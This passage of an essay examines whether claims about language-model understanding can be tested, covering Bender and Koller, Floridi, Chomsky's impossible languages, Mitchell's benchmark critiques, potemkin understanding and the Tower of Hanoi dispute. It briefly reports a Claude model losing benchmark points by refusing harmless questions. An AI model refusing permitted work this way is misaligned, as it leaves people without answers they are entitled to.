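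Bender and Koller add two narrower cases. In one, a model learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any sample inputs or outputs, and must then execute a program. In the other, it learns from English text and photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that these tests are ridiculously unfair, but they use the unfairness to show what is missing from the training data.

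One can resist the argument by rejecting the definition. Many philosophers think that a word's meaning lies at least partly in its connections to other words, and text contains many such connections. Bender and Koller reply that connections among forms are only a deeper kind of syntax, and that they leave out what people use language for.

Critics do better to accept the definition and question the claim about the data. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair a program's input with its expected output. Bender and Koller acknowledge that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these, but say that a human developer would first have to equip it to identify and interpret them. That requirement is doubtful, because a model that learns by predicting text has to predict the expected outputs too, and the most reliable way to do that is to work out what the program does. Ordinary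 prose also contains sums followed by their answers, and instructions followed by an account of what happened. How much of M a system could recover from such clues looks like an empirical question.

The argument also covers less than people on both sides tend to assume, because in its strict form it applies to few of the systems people now use. Bender and Koller allow that a system trained on data beyond form, such as images connected to text, might learn some aspects of meaning. Today's chatbots have learned from human ratings of their answers as well as from text, and many have learned from images.

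### Floridi's "agency without intelligence"

The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that AI systems are a new kind of agent, one that acts successfully without being intelligent. In a 2023 article he wrote that language models handle text with extraordinary success "while lacking any intelligence, understanding or cognitive ability". He has since compared readers who find meaning in a model's output to people who see faces in clouds, and named the effect "semantic pareidolia". Gilestro sets out the argument like this:

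1. Intelligence requires the processing of meanings.
2. Language models work statistically on the formal structure of texts, and not on their meaning.
3. So language models lack intelligence, however sophisticated their behaviour.

Gilestro objects that the argument works like a tautology, because no observation can bear on the conclusion once someone has accepted both premises. But the same is true of every valid argument. "All mammals breathe air, and whales are mammals, so whales breathe air" is not a tautology, because someone could discover that a premise is false. Observation could likewise undermine Floridi's conclusion by undermining step 2.

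Gilestro's better complaint is that Floridi has never said what finding would show that a model does more than manipulate formal structure. Floridi's argument depends on the claim that trained models never do more, which is much stronger than the undisputed claim that statistical training produced them. Gilestro offers to withdraw the complaint if Floridi, or anyone defending him, supplies a criterion.

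Floridi's 2023 article also said that models were brittle, failed at simple mathematics and could not pass the Turing Test. Later models have largely overcome several of these failures, as Gilestro notes, but Floridi's verdict has not changed. That is consistent if he meant the failures only as illustrations, but if he meant them as evidence, he should have become less certain of his verdict.

### The bear and the sum

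Bender and Koller went further than Searle, who supposed that the answers from his room were perfect. They predicted that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" because it cannot connect its words to the world. In two appendices, they printed prompts to see how a real model would do.

Bender and Koller tried the octopus's last conversation on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Their prompt was the opening of a story in which Robinson shouts that a bear is chasing him, says he has only some sticks, and asks what to do. A survivalist begins to answer, and GPT-2 had to continue. Bender and Koller printed the first five continuations. In one, the survivalist told Robinson to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, the advice was to strap the sticks to his chest. A third contained only the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt". They concluded that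 GPT-2 had learned which words tend to occur near "bear" and "sticks", but could not ground them in reality because it did not know what they meant.

For the other prompt, they asked GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals". Four of the five continuations gave a number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other turned into a scene between characters called Blake and Ruby. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM" (language model).

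OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, a few weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper. GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than its predecessor but had learned in the same way, by predicting text, so it was a pure language model by their definition. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports that GPT-3, after being shown a few worked examples, got every new two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit ones. Brown and colleagues also searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17, so GPT-3 cannot simply have copied most of its answers.

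The forecast about arithmetic therefore proved wrong almost at once. It was a surprising forecast, because even a system that understood nothing could have memorised "three plus five equals eight".

The bear example is a worse test. People who tried the prompts on GPT-3 in 2020 reported that it could handle them, but Bender and Koller had not said what a good answer would be. The right advice also depends on the species, since North American safety guidance is generally to fight back against a black bear and to play dead when a grizzly attacks in self-defence. The octopus story is even harder to test, because nobody has trained a model on the messages of two castaways.

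The octopus and these prompts do not appear in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, although critics online often credit them to it.

### What a conceptual claim can forecast

The claim that a system lacks understanding predicts failure at a task only when combined with a second claim, that the task requires understanding. The second claim is an auxiliary assumption, so Duhem's problem applies. If the system succeeds, at least one of the two claims is false, but the success does not show which.

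For the sum, Bender and Koller's B was that arithmetic word problems require a system to interpret language into an external world, here the world of arithmetic. After GPT-3, someone who still holds U can consistently say that simple addition turned out not to need this. Bender and Koller had already reasoned the same way about translation. They noted that some translation systems had learned only from separate texts in two languages. If such systems ever became as accurate as those trained on translated sentences, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding.

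However, a person who has given up B for pronouns, sums and translation has less and less reason to say that a model will fail at the next task because it does not understand. They would have to explain why the link between that task and understanding is stronger. If they give up every such link, no benchmark result can count against U, but U also no longer predicts anything about what models will do. Nor can they count a model's mistakes in favour of U, since a chatbot's ridiculous answer about a bear is as irrelevant to a purely conceptual claim as a brilliant answer would be.

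Someone who holds U may also have separate reasons to expect a model to fail, such as its record on similar tasks. Those reasons are ordinary evidence and would carry the same weight for someone who thinks models do understand.

### Bender's present view

Bender has not changed her mind about U. Her slides for a September 2023 talk, *ChatGP-why* (Bender, 2023), include a section on why language models don't "understand". In an encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), she writes that current chatbots are more complex than ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from 1966, but "at a fundamental level they are also only manipulating linguistic form". She attributes their success partly to how people read. To make sense of a text, readers imagine what its author was trying to convey, and they do this automatically, even when no one was trying to convey anything.

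This explains well why A accepted "Cool idea, great job!", but it works less well for answers whose success doesn't depend on the reader. If A follows a set of instructions and the resulting catapult throws coconuts, A's generous reading of the instructions is not what made the catapult work.

In the same article, Bender also connects understanding to performance, using a pair of sentences by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, after whom Levesque named his challenge. In one, the police denied the protestors a permit because "they" feared violence, and in the other, because "they" advocated violence. A translator into French has to know who "they" are to choose the right pronoun. Bender says that surface patterns can approximate the answer, but that working out what words refer to "in the general case requires understanding the meaning of the text".

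This is a version of B, with an exception for approximation. Unless that exception is limited, any success could count as approximation. The claim becomes testable if Bender says how often approximation should fail and on what kinds of sentences, such as those about situations unlike any in the training text.

She raises a different objection, which is that claims about what models can do extrapolate from scores on finite benchmarks and are unsupported without a theory of how the system produces correct outputs more often than chance. In her view, what people call reasoning may just be their interpretation of a system that models how words are distributed. This is a reasonable warning about words like "reasoning", but requiring a theory is too demanding as a general standard, because people knew that children could add long before anyone had a theory of how they do it. The objection also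 doesn't apply to individual achievements. If a model writes a correct proof, a reader can check it without extrapolating.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" combines claims of both kinds. The 2021 paper uses it to describe a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together word sequences it has observed, using probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". According to AInauten's summary, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, Bender told the magazine IEEE Spectrum in June 2026 that she had meant the phrase for large language models that generate text, not for all AI, and not as an insult.

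In the surrounding passage, Bender and her co-authors deny that a language model's text rests on an intent to communicate, a model of the world or an idea of what the reader is thinking. Salvaggio (2026) goes through it sentence by sentence in *🎯🦜*. He agrees with the paper about intent, since a model has no message of its own to send. He finds the claim about readers the hardest to accept, because companies use human ratings to adjust a model's answers to an imagined reader.

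The claim about intent is largely conceptual. Philosophers have to decide what would count as an intent, and a model could pass every test without having one. The claim that a model has "no model of the world" can be investigated empirically, because researchers can look inside a trained network for one, and some have reported finding simple examples. Gilestro thinks the phrase was a fair description of systems like BERT and GPT-2, and criticises people who still apply it unchanged.

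### Chomsky and impossible languages

In March 2023 the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull published an essay in the New York Times, "The False Promise of ChatGPT". Gilestro uses it as an example of the view that, because of how such a system computes, none of its output could show understanding. But the essay also includes a claim that an experiment could refute, which is that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages "with equal facility".

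An impossible language is one that no human community could acquire in the normal way. Chomsky has long argued that rules of grammar depend on how words group into phrases, never on counting words. English speakers make a question from "The man who is tall is happy" by moving the "is" that belongs to the main clause, wherever it falls in the sentence. No known language has a rule such as "put the negative after the third word". Chomsky attributes this to an innate human capacity that rules out such grammars. If a language model learned impossible languages as easily as real ones, it would lack that restriction, and linguists could learn little from it about how people acquire language.

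Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They started with a collection of about 100 million words of English and altered it to make around a dozen impossible languages. They then trained small models with the GPT-2 design from scratch on each language, and on matching unaltered or minimally altered English, using five random starting points each time. The alterations fell into three groups:

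- **Shuffles** rearranged the words of each sentence, either at random or by a fixed rule.
- **Reversals** turned all or part of a sentence backwards.
- **Hops** replaced the ending on certain verbs with a marker for singular or plural. In the control language the marker came directly after the verb, and in the impossible ones it came four words or four word-pieces later.

Kallini's group measured how well each model predicted 10,000 unseen sentences in its own language during training. The models trained on the control versions learned fastest. Random shuffling was the hardest to learn, and the hop languages came closest to the control. The group also measured how strongly the models predicted the verb marker in its proper place, and the models trained on the control language predicted it most strongly. The group concluded that Chomsky's claim was wrong.

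"Mission: Impossible Language Models" is right to reject Chomsky's claim if "equal facility" covers every impossible language. However, shuffling a sentence at random destroys much of the information that would help anyone predict the next word, so it is not surprising that models do badly on shuffled sentences. Chomsky's argument is about languages that are perfectly regular but use the wrong kind of rule. Only the hop languages, which place a marker four words or tokens after the verb, come near to testing it. The differences there were much smaller, and the models did learn to count to four, though less efficiently.

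The linguist Tim Hunter (2025) found another problem with that comparison. The marker is next to its verb in the control language but some distance away in the impossible languages, so the models may have had more trouble with the impossible languages because of the distance rather than the counting rule. A fair control would also put the marker at a distance, but in a position determined by the sentence's phrase structure. If models learned that language more easily than the counting one, they would show the preference that Chomsky says they lack.

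Two later studies extended the experiment beyond English and came to different conclusions. *Anything Goes?* (Xiulin Yang et al., 2025) tested GPT-2 models on twelve languages from four families. The models could mostly tell a real language from its own impossible versions, but they learned some impossible versions of one language more easily than some other real languages. Yang's group concluded that the models have some humanlike preferences, but weaker ones than people have. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Imry Ziv et al., 2025) tested a wider range of languages and alterations. In most cases, GPT-2 learned the real and the impossible version equally easily, as Chomsky had said.

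So the results refute the claim in its most general form but leave open the narrower claim about rules that involve counting. All of these experiments used small models of a 2019 design, and a larger model could behave differently. Chomsky's defenders have also disputed the controls and measurements, rather than claiming that no experiment could matter. Even a clear result would not decide whether models understand language, because a model might match every human preference about grammar and still, on Searle's argument or on Bender and Koller's, not understand what any sentence means.

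## The argument that a high score is weak evidence of ability

Searle and Bender base their arguments on what a computer program or a language model is. Other sceptics think an experiment could show that a model has some general ability, but that most benchmark scores do not. They would change their minds if they saw good evidence, so they disagree with the optimists about what counts as good evidence.

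Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is a prominent sceptic of this kind. In 2022, Mitchell and Krakauer pointed out that the names of popular benchmarks, such as "reading comprehension" and "commonsense reasoning", imply that a system needs humanlike understanding to score well. BERT's success on the argument test had already cast doubt on this. They added that very large models can pick up statistical patterns that no person would notice, and that perhaps any such test contains patterns that allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding.

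Anyone could use that last suggestion to dismiss any score, because nobody can prove that a test contains no undetected pattern. The objection becomes testable when the sceptic names a pattern and works out how the model would do without it. Mitchell and Krakauer also asked whether "shortcut" would still be the right word if such patterns gave a model abilities equal to human understanding. They thought this might count as a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

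Mitchell still holds most of this view. Quanta Magazine's August 2026 interview, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, reports her argument that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and should borrow some from psychologists who study babies and animals. In another interview, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she said that dealing with novelty takes something like a "world model", and that she doesn't think language models have that capacity yet. The "yet" leaves room for a later model to prove her wrong. Unlike some of the conceptual sceptics, she is agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body.

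### Rival explanations of a high score

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of her lecture at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, Mitchell lists several ways a model can score well on a test without having the ability the test is named after.

One reason to doubt a high score is contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions in training. Results from the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, hint at this. Students did better on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, which suggests that the 2025 questions were easier, but AI models did worse on them. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) suggests that the models may have seen the older questions in training. Removing exact copies from the training data would not fully solve the problem,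 because a model may also piece together an answer from similar questions, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval".

Mitchell illustrates shortcuts with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. Observers suspected a hoax, but Hans could answer correctly without his trainer, and an official inquiry in 1904 found his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping when he saw tiny changes in the questioner's expression. Giving him more sums would never have revealed this, because his method worked on all of them.

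Developers can also tune a model to a test, or publish only flattering results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* cites a 2025 study that found selective reporting by companies had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of chatbots.

A machine may genuinely solve a task but use a method that people don't. Its score is then good evidence that it can do the task, but poor evidence of the other abilities that the same score would imply in a person. For example, employers can infer a lot about a human doctor from a pass on a medical licensing exam, because people who pass it usually have other relevant abilities.

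These explanations make different predictions. If contamination explains a high score, the score should drop on newly written questions. If a shortcut explains it, the score should drop when the cue is removed. A model tuned to one benchmark should do worse on others that test the same ability. After a 2023 study found that GPT-3 matched or beat people at analogies such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?", Mitchell and her collaborator Martha Lewis tested whether the result held for invented alphabets, in which some letters were out of order or symbols replaced the letters. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and its immediate successors did substantially worse. This is evidence that those models, now several generations old, lacked a general skill at analogy.

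### Right answers from unintended rules

Mitchell's group later looked for shortcuts in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test of abstract reasoning created by the AI researcher François Chollet. Its puzzles are made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In late 2024, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% at its highest setting, which Chollet called a genuine breakthrough.

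Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three models 480 simpler puzzles of the same type and asked them to state the rule as well as draw the answer. Without extra tools, o3 got 77% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. They then judged whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended. The models received the grids as numbers, with each colour arbitrarily coded from 0 to 9. In one puzzle, the right answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave that colour, but its stated rule was to find the rarest colours and choose the one with the second-lowest code. Because the codes were arbitrary, that rule fitted the examples by coincidence.

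When o3 could write and run code, about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. Beger and colleagues found that the models' stated rules matched their answers in over 90% of the cases they examined, though this does not prove that the rules caused the answers. The comparison with people is less certain, because about 19% of the human rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those were unintended, people would have done little better than o3. People also saw colours instead of numbers, so nobody knows whether they would have been misled by the same coincidences.

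Still, the experiment weakens the inference from o3's score to humanlike abstraction. A rule based on the numbers that encode the colours will fail when those numbers change. Beger and colleagues report preliminary signs that models had overfitted to the usual coding on ARC and its successor. They tested no models newer than o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025.

### Potemkin understanding

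In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why an exam can work for people and fail for machines. There are endless possible questions about haiku, but a teacher can tell from a handful of answers whether a student understands the form, because people misunderstand it in only a few regular ways. A student who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to expose the mistake.

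To make this exact, let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f marks each of them as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people actually have. A "keystone" set S is a smallest set of questions from X for which

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

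Anyone who gets all the keystone questions right understands the concept. This depends on the person's interpretation, f, being in F_h, the set of interpretations people might have. Let F_l be the set that language models might have. If F_l includes interpretations that no person would have, a model could agree with f* on every keystone question and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend. They conclude that an exam made for people is a valid test of models if F_l = F_h, but it would be enough for F_l to contain nothing outside F_h.

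To look for such cases, they used definitions as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then gave the models three kinds of task on the concepts they had defined correctly:

- **Classification.** Decide whether something is an example of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme.
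- **Generation.** Produce an example that meets certain conditions, such as a game in which one player has a dominant strategy.
- **Editing.** Change or complete something so that it becomes an example, or stops being one, such as filling in the missing part of a haiku.

The "potemkin rate" is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. It was 40% for generation, 40% for editing, and 55% for classification. The models actually got about 27% of the classification questions wrong, but guessing would get half of them right, so the group doubled the error rate to make 100% mean no better than chance.

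In one example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme. A person who could explain the scheme and recognise the mistake would be unlikely to make it.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tried an automatic method. After a model answered a question from a standard benchmark correctly, it wrote related questions, answered them and later graded its own answers. It was also told to write some slightly wrong answers, to catch a grader that approved everything. Models disagreed with themselves in about 31% of cases, which the researchers doubled to get a potemkin rate of 62%. They call this a lower bound because a model that marks a correct answer wrong still shows misunderstanding, and a model that approves its own mistake goes undetected.

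The theoretical argument is stronger than the measurements. It shows that someone who gives a model an exam designed for people needs a reason to think the model's mistakes will be like ours. But the definition treats any wrong answer as a sign of a wrong interpretation, even though a person who understands haiku can miscount syllables. To show that people would not make the same errors, the group relied on examples of the models' failures rather than scores from people who took the same tests.

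The measures also fail one of the checks for construct validity, because tests of the same thing should agree and these do not. In a separate experiment, the group asked models to write an example of a concept and later to judge whether it was one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the most inconsistent models in that experiment but had the lowest potemkin rate on the automatic test. OpenAI's o3-mini was the most consistent but had a high potemkin rate. At least one of the two tests must be measuring something besides a general failure to grasp concepts. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates should not be read as estimates for current models.

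### Estimating ability from many benchmarks

Even if each benchmark is flawed, combining many of them might give a better estimate of the ability they are meant to measure. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns of the University of Oxford compared three ways of combining them.

Psychologists use latent factor models to infer hidden abilities from patterns in test scores. If people who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on others, a single hidden ability may explain all the scores. When researchers apply this method to language models, the strongest "ability" they find is mostly a stand-in for size, because larger models tend to be better at nearly everything.

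Computer scientists have used scaling laws to predict a model's performance from its size or the computing power used to train it. One version condenses a model's scores on many benchmarks into a few numbers and uses those to predict its scores on new benchmarks. But this method doesn't account for measurement error separately, so it treats the quirks of particular benchmarks as part of a model's ability.

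Kearns combined the two in what he calls a structured capabilities model:

size → abilities → benchmark scores, with some measurement error

In Kearns's model, size partly determines the abilities, and the abilities partly determine the scores. He fitted all three models to public leaderboard results on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. His described the data more economically than the latent factor model and had no dominant factor standing in for size. It also predicted scores on held-back tasks more accurately than the scaling-law model.

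An empirical sceptic could accept this kind of prediction as evidence of ability. If an estimate of "mathematical reasoning" from ten benchmarks predicts the score on an eleventh, it is measuring more than familiarity with the first ten. However, averaging removes only the errors that differ from one benchmark to another. If developers train on material resembling all eleven, the scores will rise together, as they would if the models had become better at mathematical reasoning. The method also requires each model's size, which the companies behind the leading models usually keep secret.

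### Humanity's First Exam

Asking the same thing more than once also makes a score more informative. *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google study by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (November 2026), used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those within a family differ in details but require the same skill. The researchers sampled six answers to each question from each of 18 models.

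Its strictest measure estimates how often a model would get 16 answers in a row right, four for each question in a family. If a model gets c of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is

[c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3)] / [6 × 5 × 4 × 3]

A question scores 100% if all six answers are correct and 33% if five are. The family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, so one wrong answer out of 24 lowers it to 33%.

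| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right four times out of four | Right on all 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

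The best five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict measure. Each could answer at least one question in every family, so Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability. That conclusion is less clear for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its scores for "at least once" and "every time" are almost the same, which means that it got about 11 questions wrong on practically every try. It could answer other questions in the same families, but something about those 11 made it fail consistently.

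The exam also compares the errors of people and models, which bears on the main assumption of the potemkin argument. Across 19 kinds of task, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, but had little trouble counting objects and reading text in images, where models were weak. The two groups did not answer all the same questions, but five earlier models showed the same broad pattern on all the questions that people had tried. So even for the models of late 2026, passing a hard test does not guarantee passing an easier one.

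Shortcuts also persist. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or had accepted a false premise. But most of the wrong answers, 73%, were errors of visual perception.

The scores do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the group kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. They also do not show that people are more reliable. People answered only the first question in each family, once each, and got 90.8% right, a lower score than that of any of the five models in the table. Someone with that chance of success on every question would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because people's mistakes cluster on harder questions, but it would probably still be well below 100%.

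### Failures are ambiguous too

Those who think models are more capable than sceptics allow can reply that if a model can answer correctly without the ability being tested, it can also answer wrongly despite having it. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion.

Mitchell accepts this, and she gives an example from research on infants in her lecture. The psychologist Jean Piaget saw that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers think the babies do know, but may forget about the toy while it is out of sight or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to get it.

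*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar case for AI. A model trained only to predict text may not answer in the required format when asked about someone's false belief, yet it may assign a higher probability to the right continuation than to the wrong one. Comparisons between models and people can also be unfair if only the people get instructions and practice.

Mitchell's own group found that a model can have an ability and still score low. When Beger and colleagues showed o3 the puzzles as images and let it run code, it produced the right grid only 29% of the time but stated the intended rule 40% of the time. It had often understood the puzzle but made mistakes such as misjudging the grid's size.

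Some failures on Humanity's First Exam have even less to do with ability. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 percentage points on the strict measure because it refused to answer some of the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35% with little time to reason and 68% with the maximum. A critic who quoted only the 35% would mislead readers about the model's ability, as would an optimist who quoted a contaminated score.

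### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple started a well-known argument about how to interpret a model's failure on a test. They tested "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

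The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to nearly zero. As they approached that point, they also began to write less reasoning, though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle made no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time, yet failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. The researchers suspected that the model had seen fewer examples of river crossings in training. They suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", and some commentators took the results as proof that the models could not reason at all.

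Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments were at fault. His best point concerns the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and counted every one as a failure. This is a plain error, but it does not explain why Claude failed the three-pair puzzle, which is solvable.

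Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write the moves, or stopped early to avoid running out. He estimated that each move takes about ten tokens, the word pieces in which models read and write, so eight disks need about 2,550 tokens. The limit was 64,000 tokens, enough for 12 disks, so running out of room cannot explain a collapse at eight. A model may still stop early. When someone repeated the test, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

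When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, several models wrote it correctly. He admits that he ran too few trials for firm conclusions. The models may also have recalled the program from training, since the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses and they had probably seen the solution many times.

Simple slips could also produce a collapse. Lawsen points out that if each step succeeds with probability p, a solution of T steps succeeds with probability pᵀ, unless the model notices and corrects its errors. Suppose a model knows the method but makes an uncorrected mistake in one move out of 100. It will solve the puzzle with five disks 73% of the time (0.99³¹), with eight disks 8% of the time (0.99²⁵⁵) and with ten disks almost never. Its accuracy collapses even though it still knows the method. Slips would also explain why supplying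 the method didn't help, but not why the models wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues reran both puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They left out the impossible river crossings, and the model reliably solved a crossing with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where few sequences of moves work, so the number of pairs was a poor guide to difficulty.

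For the Tower of Hanoi, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. This counts against Lawsen's explanation for that model, and they attribute the failures partly to limits in its reasoning. But slips could still explain the failures, because the model had to get every move right across all the short answers.

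After these exchanges, the original result supports the narrower claim that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures without outside help. It is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right in 98% of the families about mathematics and following procedures, though those tasks are much shorter than an eight-disk solution. The suggestion of a fundamental barrier to reasoning is harder to defend, because AI has since contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Kelly and colleagues mention this progress in the same paragraph as the simple tasks that models still get wrong.

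## Untestable claims made by optimists and by those who predict catastrophe

When a model fails at a long puzzle or misreads a picture, people who expect fast progress often answer that a larger model will succeed. They have often been right. But they give no size or date, so they can repeat the answer if the next model fails too. Anyone who asks sceptics what would change their minds should ask the same of optimists and of people who predict that AI will kill everyone.

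### Scale, general intelligence and "sparks"

In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then a research director at DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that the game was over and it was "all about scale now". He listed the work that remained, which included bigger models but also more efficient ones, smarter memory and new kinds of data. If all of these count as scale, almost any improvement confirms the claim, and a failure shows only that the work is unfinished.

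Claims about scale can be much more exact. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as the computing power C used to train it rises, roughly according to

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computing power should therefore multiply the loss by about 0.89. If larger models had stopped improving at this rate, the formula would have been wrong. But it describes average error over a great deal of text, and doesn't imply that any particular failure will disappear. Someone who cites it to show that scale will fix everything is adding a claim of their own.

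An optimist could make that extra claim testable with a prediction about the few questions on Humanity's First Exam that GPT-6.2 Astra kept getting wrong. The prediction could be that, by the end of 2027, a model trained by the same method with ten times the computing power will answer new versions of those questions correctly nine times out of ten. The method has to be the same because otherwise a success might be due to better training data.

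The claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near is vague, even with a date, unless the term is defined. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collects forecasts that use very different definitions. The programmer Victor Taelin meant a program that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does. David Patterson meant AI that can do all jobs. OpenAI's September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, suggests that AI now meets Taelin's definition, but AI is still far from meeting Patterson's. An optimist who never chose a definition can therefore either announce success or ask for more time.

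One forecast in the collection avoids the term. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave 2028 as his median date for an AI that can do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing receipts and emailing people for missing invoices. He could test this by giving an AI the task.

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about an early version of GPT-4. They reported impressive feats, such as drawing a unicorn in computer code, and also failures at planning and arithmetic. They admitted that their approach was subjective and informal. The word "sparks" makes the title's claim untestable, because each success counts as a spark and each failure shows only that general intelligence hasn't fully developed yet.

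GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn suggests a testable claim, that GPT-4 draws objects in code better than its predecessor. Someone outside Microsoft could have chosen 200 objects and asked both models to draw each one in code, with judges naming the objects without knowing which model drew them. If GPT-4 had done no better, the unicorn would have been a lucky choice of object.

### Forecasts for 2025

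Some optimists do give dates. Taylor scored these forecasts about 2025, made in 2024 or 2025:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Taylor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AI "smarter than any single human" | Mostly false |
| Aidan McLau | 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models solves a Millennium Prize problem | False |
| Victor Taelin | His company has AGI, by his own definition | False |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | False in the relevant sense |
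| An anonymous forecaster | 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge | False (the best score was 37.2%) |
| Miles Brundage | AI capable of causing a very serious incident | Likely false |

Taylor warns that people who make striking forecasts about the next year tend to expect a lot from AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has the same bias because it tracks what it calls the loudest predictions. By August 2026, five of its twelve forecasts had been settled, and only one, a gold-medal score for AI at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true.

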